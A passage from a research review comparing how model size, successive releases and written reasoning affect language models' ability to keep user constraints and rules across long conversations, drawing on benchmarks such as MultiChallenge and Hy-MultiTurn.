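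### Size within one family

Dokme and Heck provide the clearest comparison of model sizes. They wrote 480 pairs of dialogues in which a user mentions two possible values, such as a cheap and an expensive hotel. The dialogues in each pair differ only in a closing remark, which makes one value valid in the first dialogue and the other valid in the second. A model passes only if it chooses correctly in both, so it can't pass by always choosing the same value.

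| Family | Smaller model | Pairs passed | Larger model | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 2.7% | 72B | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 21.0% | 70B | 72.1% |
| Mistral | 7B | 25.8% | 24B | 58.8% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 9.0% | 32B | 41.0% |

Results range from 2.7% for a small Qwen model to 72.1% for a large Llama model. Within the same family, larger models score 32 to 57 points higher than smaller ones. The two Mistral models differ in release as well as size, so newer training may account for part of their gain.

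The smallest Qwen model chose the valid value in 43.4% of the individual dialogues, although its score looks worse than guessing. In about four fifths of the pairs, it was right in exactly one of the two dialogues, as would be expected of a model that ignored the closing remark.

Size made less difference when the model only had to supply a value the user had stated at least three turns earlier. Accuracy was 56.9% for the small Llama model and 57.2% for the large one, while the other families gained between 4 and 11 points. A larger model may therefore be much more likely to suggest ham for Ben, but only slightly more likely to recall what the user said about Ana and nuts.

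Larger models didn't always leave out fewer constraints. In simulated bookings, Qwen's omissions fell from 29 per 100 searches in the 7B model to 17 in the 72B model, and OLMo's fell from 11 to 6, but Llama's rose from 13 to 33. The comparison is rough because each model's searches affect what the simulated user says next, so the conversations weren't identical.

The old statement also keeps some influence in large models. Four turns after a change, three of the four larger models depended about equally on the original wording of the old and new values, while three of the four smaller models depended more on that of the old value.

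Two results described earlier also favour larger models. Qwen3-8B often went back to a withdrawn programming rule, but Qwen3-Max never did. In one version of the line puzzles, adding people made Llama 3 8B less accurate but not Llama 3 70B. The second result is rare evidence on model size and the number of entities together, though it involves no rules.

### Successive generations

The longest record of progress comes from *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of conversations that test four skills. These are following an instruction from the first message throughout the conversation, using an earlier detail that the final request doesn't mention (called inference memory), revising a text through several versions, and staying consistent with earlier replies. In one inference memory conversation, the judge checks whether any dessert recipe in the reply contains nuts, which is almost exactly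 Ana's case.

Frontier models all scored below 50% when the benchmark appeared in January 2025. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, shows how three families have developed since then. Each row runs from older to newer models:

| Family | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash: 36.4% | 2.5 Pro: 53.6% | 3 Pro: 65.7% | 3.1 Pro: 71.4% |
| GPT | 4.1: 39.4% | 5: 63.2% | 5.1: 63.4% | 5.4 Pro: 69.2% |
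| Claude Opus | 4: 58.6% | 4.1: 57.2% | 4.5: 59.0% | 4.6: 56.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark has the highest score, 75.5%. Gemini has improved most, and Claude Opus has hardly changed. But the models in these rows differ in more than generation. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a smaller type of model than the Pro versions, GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering while the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 versions tested do, and the Opus 4.6 score is for the model without reasoning.

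The first results also made progress look faster than it was. Scale Labs kept only conversations that at least three of six models from 2024 had failed, which lowered those models' scores. In February 2026 it changed the judge model and revised the questions for 54 tasks, so earlier and later scores aren't strictly comparable.

Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that models improved most at following early instructions and at inference memory, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 82.0%. The best score for revising a text through several versions was only 57.5%. Gupta and Siegel wondered whether about 66% overall might be a soft ceiling for current methods, but three models have since scored higher.

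*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows that a new model release can improve at one skill while getting worse at another. It has 209 tasks in Chinese, each with 12 to 76 turns, based on six recurring failures of a real chatbot. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers that are easy to keep. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

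On a scale that gives partial credit, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.1%, K2.6 67.0% and K3 74.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% and GPT-5.5 77.2%. Claude Opus fell slightly, from 71.6% in version 4.6 to 70.8% in version 4.7. Its score for working out what a word like "it" referred to many turns earlier rose by 18 points, but its scores fell by 7 points for using facts mentioned in passing and by 8.5 points for tracking changed values.

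GPT-5.5 met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies, the highest share of any model tested. The researchers chose tasks partly for their difficulty, so this doesn't mean it fails in most ordinary conversations.

### The current models

Neither benchmark has results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so their scores on other tests have to serve as indirect evidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for MRCR, in which a model must find a particular reply in a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests. With eight such requests and 512,000 to a million tokens of text, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. At half that length, Astra scored 100% and Sol 91.5%.

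This is strong evidence that the best models can now tell similar items apart in very long texts when asked for one of them. It doesn't show that they follow a rule that nobody mentions again. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and overlooked earlier constraints, and that Astra is better at keeping to the whole task, but the launch page gives no measurements of this. The MRCR results also don't cover the newest version, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra as its replacement.

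Current models still miss many rules when they have a lot to follow. Surge AI's benchmark page, *DAYJOB*, includes a test in which agents must follow a 100-page company handbook. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 36.6%. In another test, where some rules depend on others or apply only under certain conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 70.3%.

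Neither test measures how well a model keeps a user's rule over a long chat, but together with the MRCR results, they suggest that applying rules is now a bigger problem for these models than finding text. The earlier results on implied changes of preference also fit this, since cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help GPT-6 Astra.

### Reasoning before the answer

Ye and colleagues' benchmark includes five models that can run with or without written reasoning: two versions each of Kimi and Hy3, and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Reasoning raised all five overall scores, by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The table gives the average of the five models for each skill, and the smallest and largest change in any one model:

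| What the model has to do | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out objects by several attributes | 58.2% | 78.7% | +17.6 to +23.5 |
| Use a fact mentioned in passing | 31.0% | 49.1% | +13.1 to +21.0 |
| Follow many accumulated and revised rules | 64.4% | 77.5% | +3.2 to +22.0 |
| Work out what "it" refers to many turns back | 38.9% | 46.2% | +3.6 to +12.5 |
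| Use the latest version of each value | 60.4% | 63.5% | −9.4 to +10.3 |
| Hold off until a stated condition is met | 54.3% | 55.2% | −1.4 to +2.6 |

The tasks in the first row are the most similar to a dinner with several guests. A typical task describes ten plants by type, location and symptoms, then asks for notes on the plants that meet a combination of conditions. In these tasks, all models read the same earlier replies, so the gain must come from reasoning about the final request.

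For passing facts and changed values, each model instead read its own earlier replies. Ye and colleagues found in a side experiment that keeping the assistant's replies helped models remember passing facts, while removing the replies reduced errors with changed values. Kimi K2.5, the model that lost 9.4 points, may have been misled by outdated values in its own replies, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

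Reasoning barely helped with the last skill in the table. In one task that tests it, the user sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, then asks for a quarantine plan before any of the conditions has been met. Models tend to write the plan anyway. This looks like the conflict described earlier between an old rule and a new request, and thinking for longer doesn't seem to resolve it.

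The share of replies that met every requirement also rose by only 1.7 to 6.5 points. Reasoning often fixed part of a reply without making the whole reply correct.

Reasoning had mixed effects in other comparisons. On MultiChallenge, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% in its reasoning version and 51.2% in its instant version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with reasoning, falling from 56.0% without it to 37.2% at the maximum setting. Scale Labs doesn't explain this drop. The same model came sixth of 22 in Ye and colleagues' test with reasoning set to high, so its answers aren't generally poor when it reasons. The drop may have a technical cause, such as replies hitting a length limit.

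In Xiong and colleagues' test of shared voice assistants, the share of scenes that Gemma 4-12B passed fell by 2.8 percentage points when it used reasoning. But reasoning also reduced how often the model spoke before anyone had addressed it, from 85.9% of the relevant tests to 66.1%. In Laban and colleagues' test, reasoning models also had no advantage.

Reasoning also makes replies slower and more expensive, because the model has to generate more text. In Ye and colleagues' test, though, Hy3 with reasoning came within 10 points of GPT-5.5, and the estimated cost of its final reply was about one fiftieth as much.

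### When the smaller model wins

Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same company. In StateTrack-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini failed 2 of 125 replies and GPT-5.4 failed 7. Both scores were close to perfect, so the test could barely distinguish the two models, and a difference of five replies could be chance. In DriftBench, which is harder, GPT-5.4 did better than the mini version.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the voice scenes that test whether a rule applies to one person or to the group, but only by one scene out of 96 (74.0% to 72.9%). Flash had a larger lead in scenes where a firm requirement conflicts with a preference, 77.1% to 69.8%, but was much worse at keeping information from a particular person, 67.7% to 85.4%. Flash was released later, so it may have had better training for some of these skills.

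A later release can make a substantial difference on the MultiChallenge leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 60.6%, ahead of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53.6% but well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude 4.5 generation, the small Haiku scored 50.5%, the medium-sized Sonnet 55.3% and the large Opus 59.0%, all with reasoning enabled. Size therefore still seems to help within a generation, although companies rarely publish how large their models are or how their training differed.

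### Do stronger models still need help?

Few researchers have tested a remedy on both a small and a large model from the same family. Xiang tested an attention boost on two Qwen models, though both were tiny. The boost helped the 0.5B model keep to French far more than it helped the 1.5B model, which already did well without it.

Dokme and Heck's controller improved both task completion and search accuracy in all five models they tested, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger OLMo model completed more tasks with the controller than with the separately trained model that wrote out the constraints, while the smaller OLMo model did better with the separately trained model. This comparison covers only one model family, so it can't establish whether the controller's advantage generally grows with size.

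Comparisons between models suggest that the benefit of reminders and checks depends mainly on how often a model fails without them. A list of current rules stopped Qwen3-8B from returning to withdrawn rules, but Qwen3-Max made no such errors even without the list. Repeating and checking the rule helped Gemini 3.1 Pro far more than GPT-5.4, which seldom failed without it.

Strong models can benefit from help as much as weaker ones do on tasks where they still fail often. Liu and colleagues' mediator helped GPT-5.2 slightly more than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A remedy can also help more as the task gets longer, as the separate record of permissions did for gpt-oss-120b.

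Nobody yet knows whether the same holds for training. Varshney and Yadav trained only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to stop following withdrawn rules. A larger model might learn this without getting worse at following other instructions, or it might follow withdrawn rules so rarely without the training that the training isn't worthwhile.
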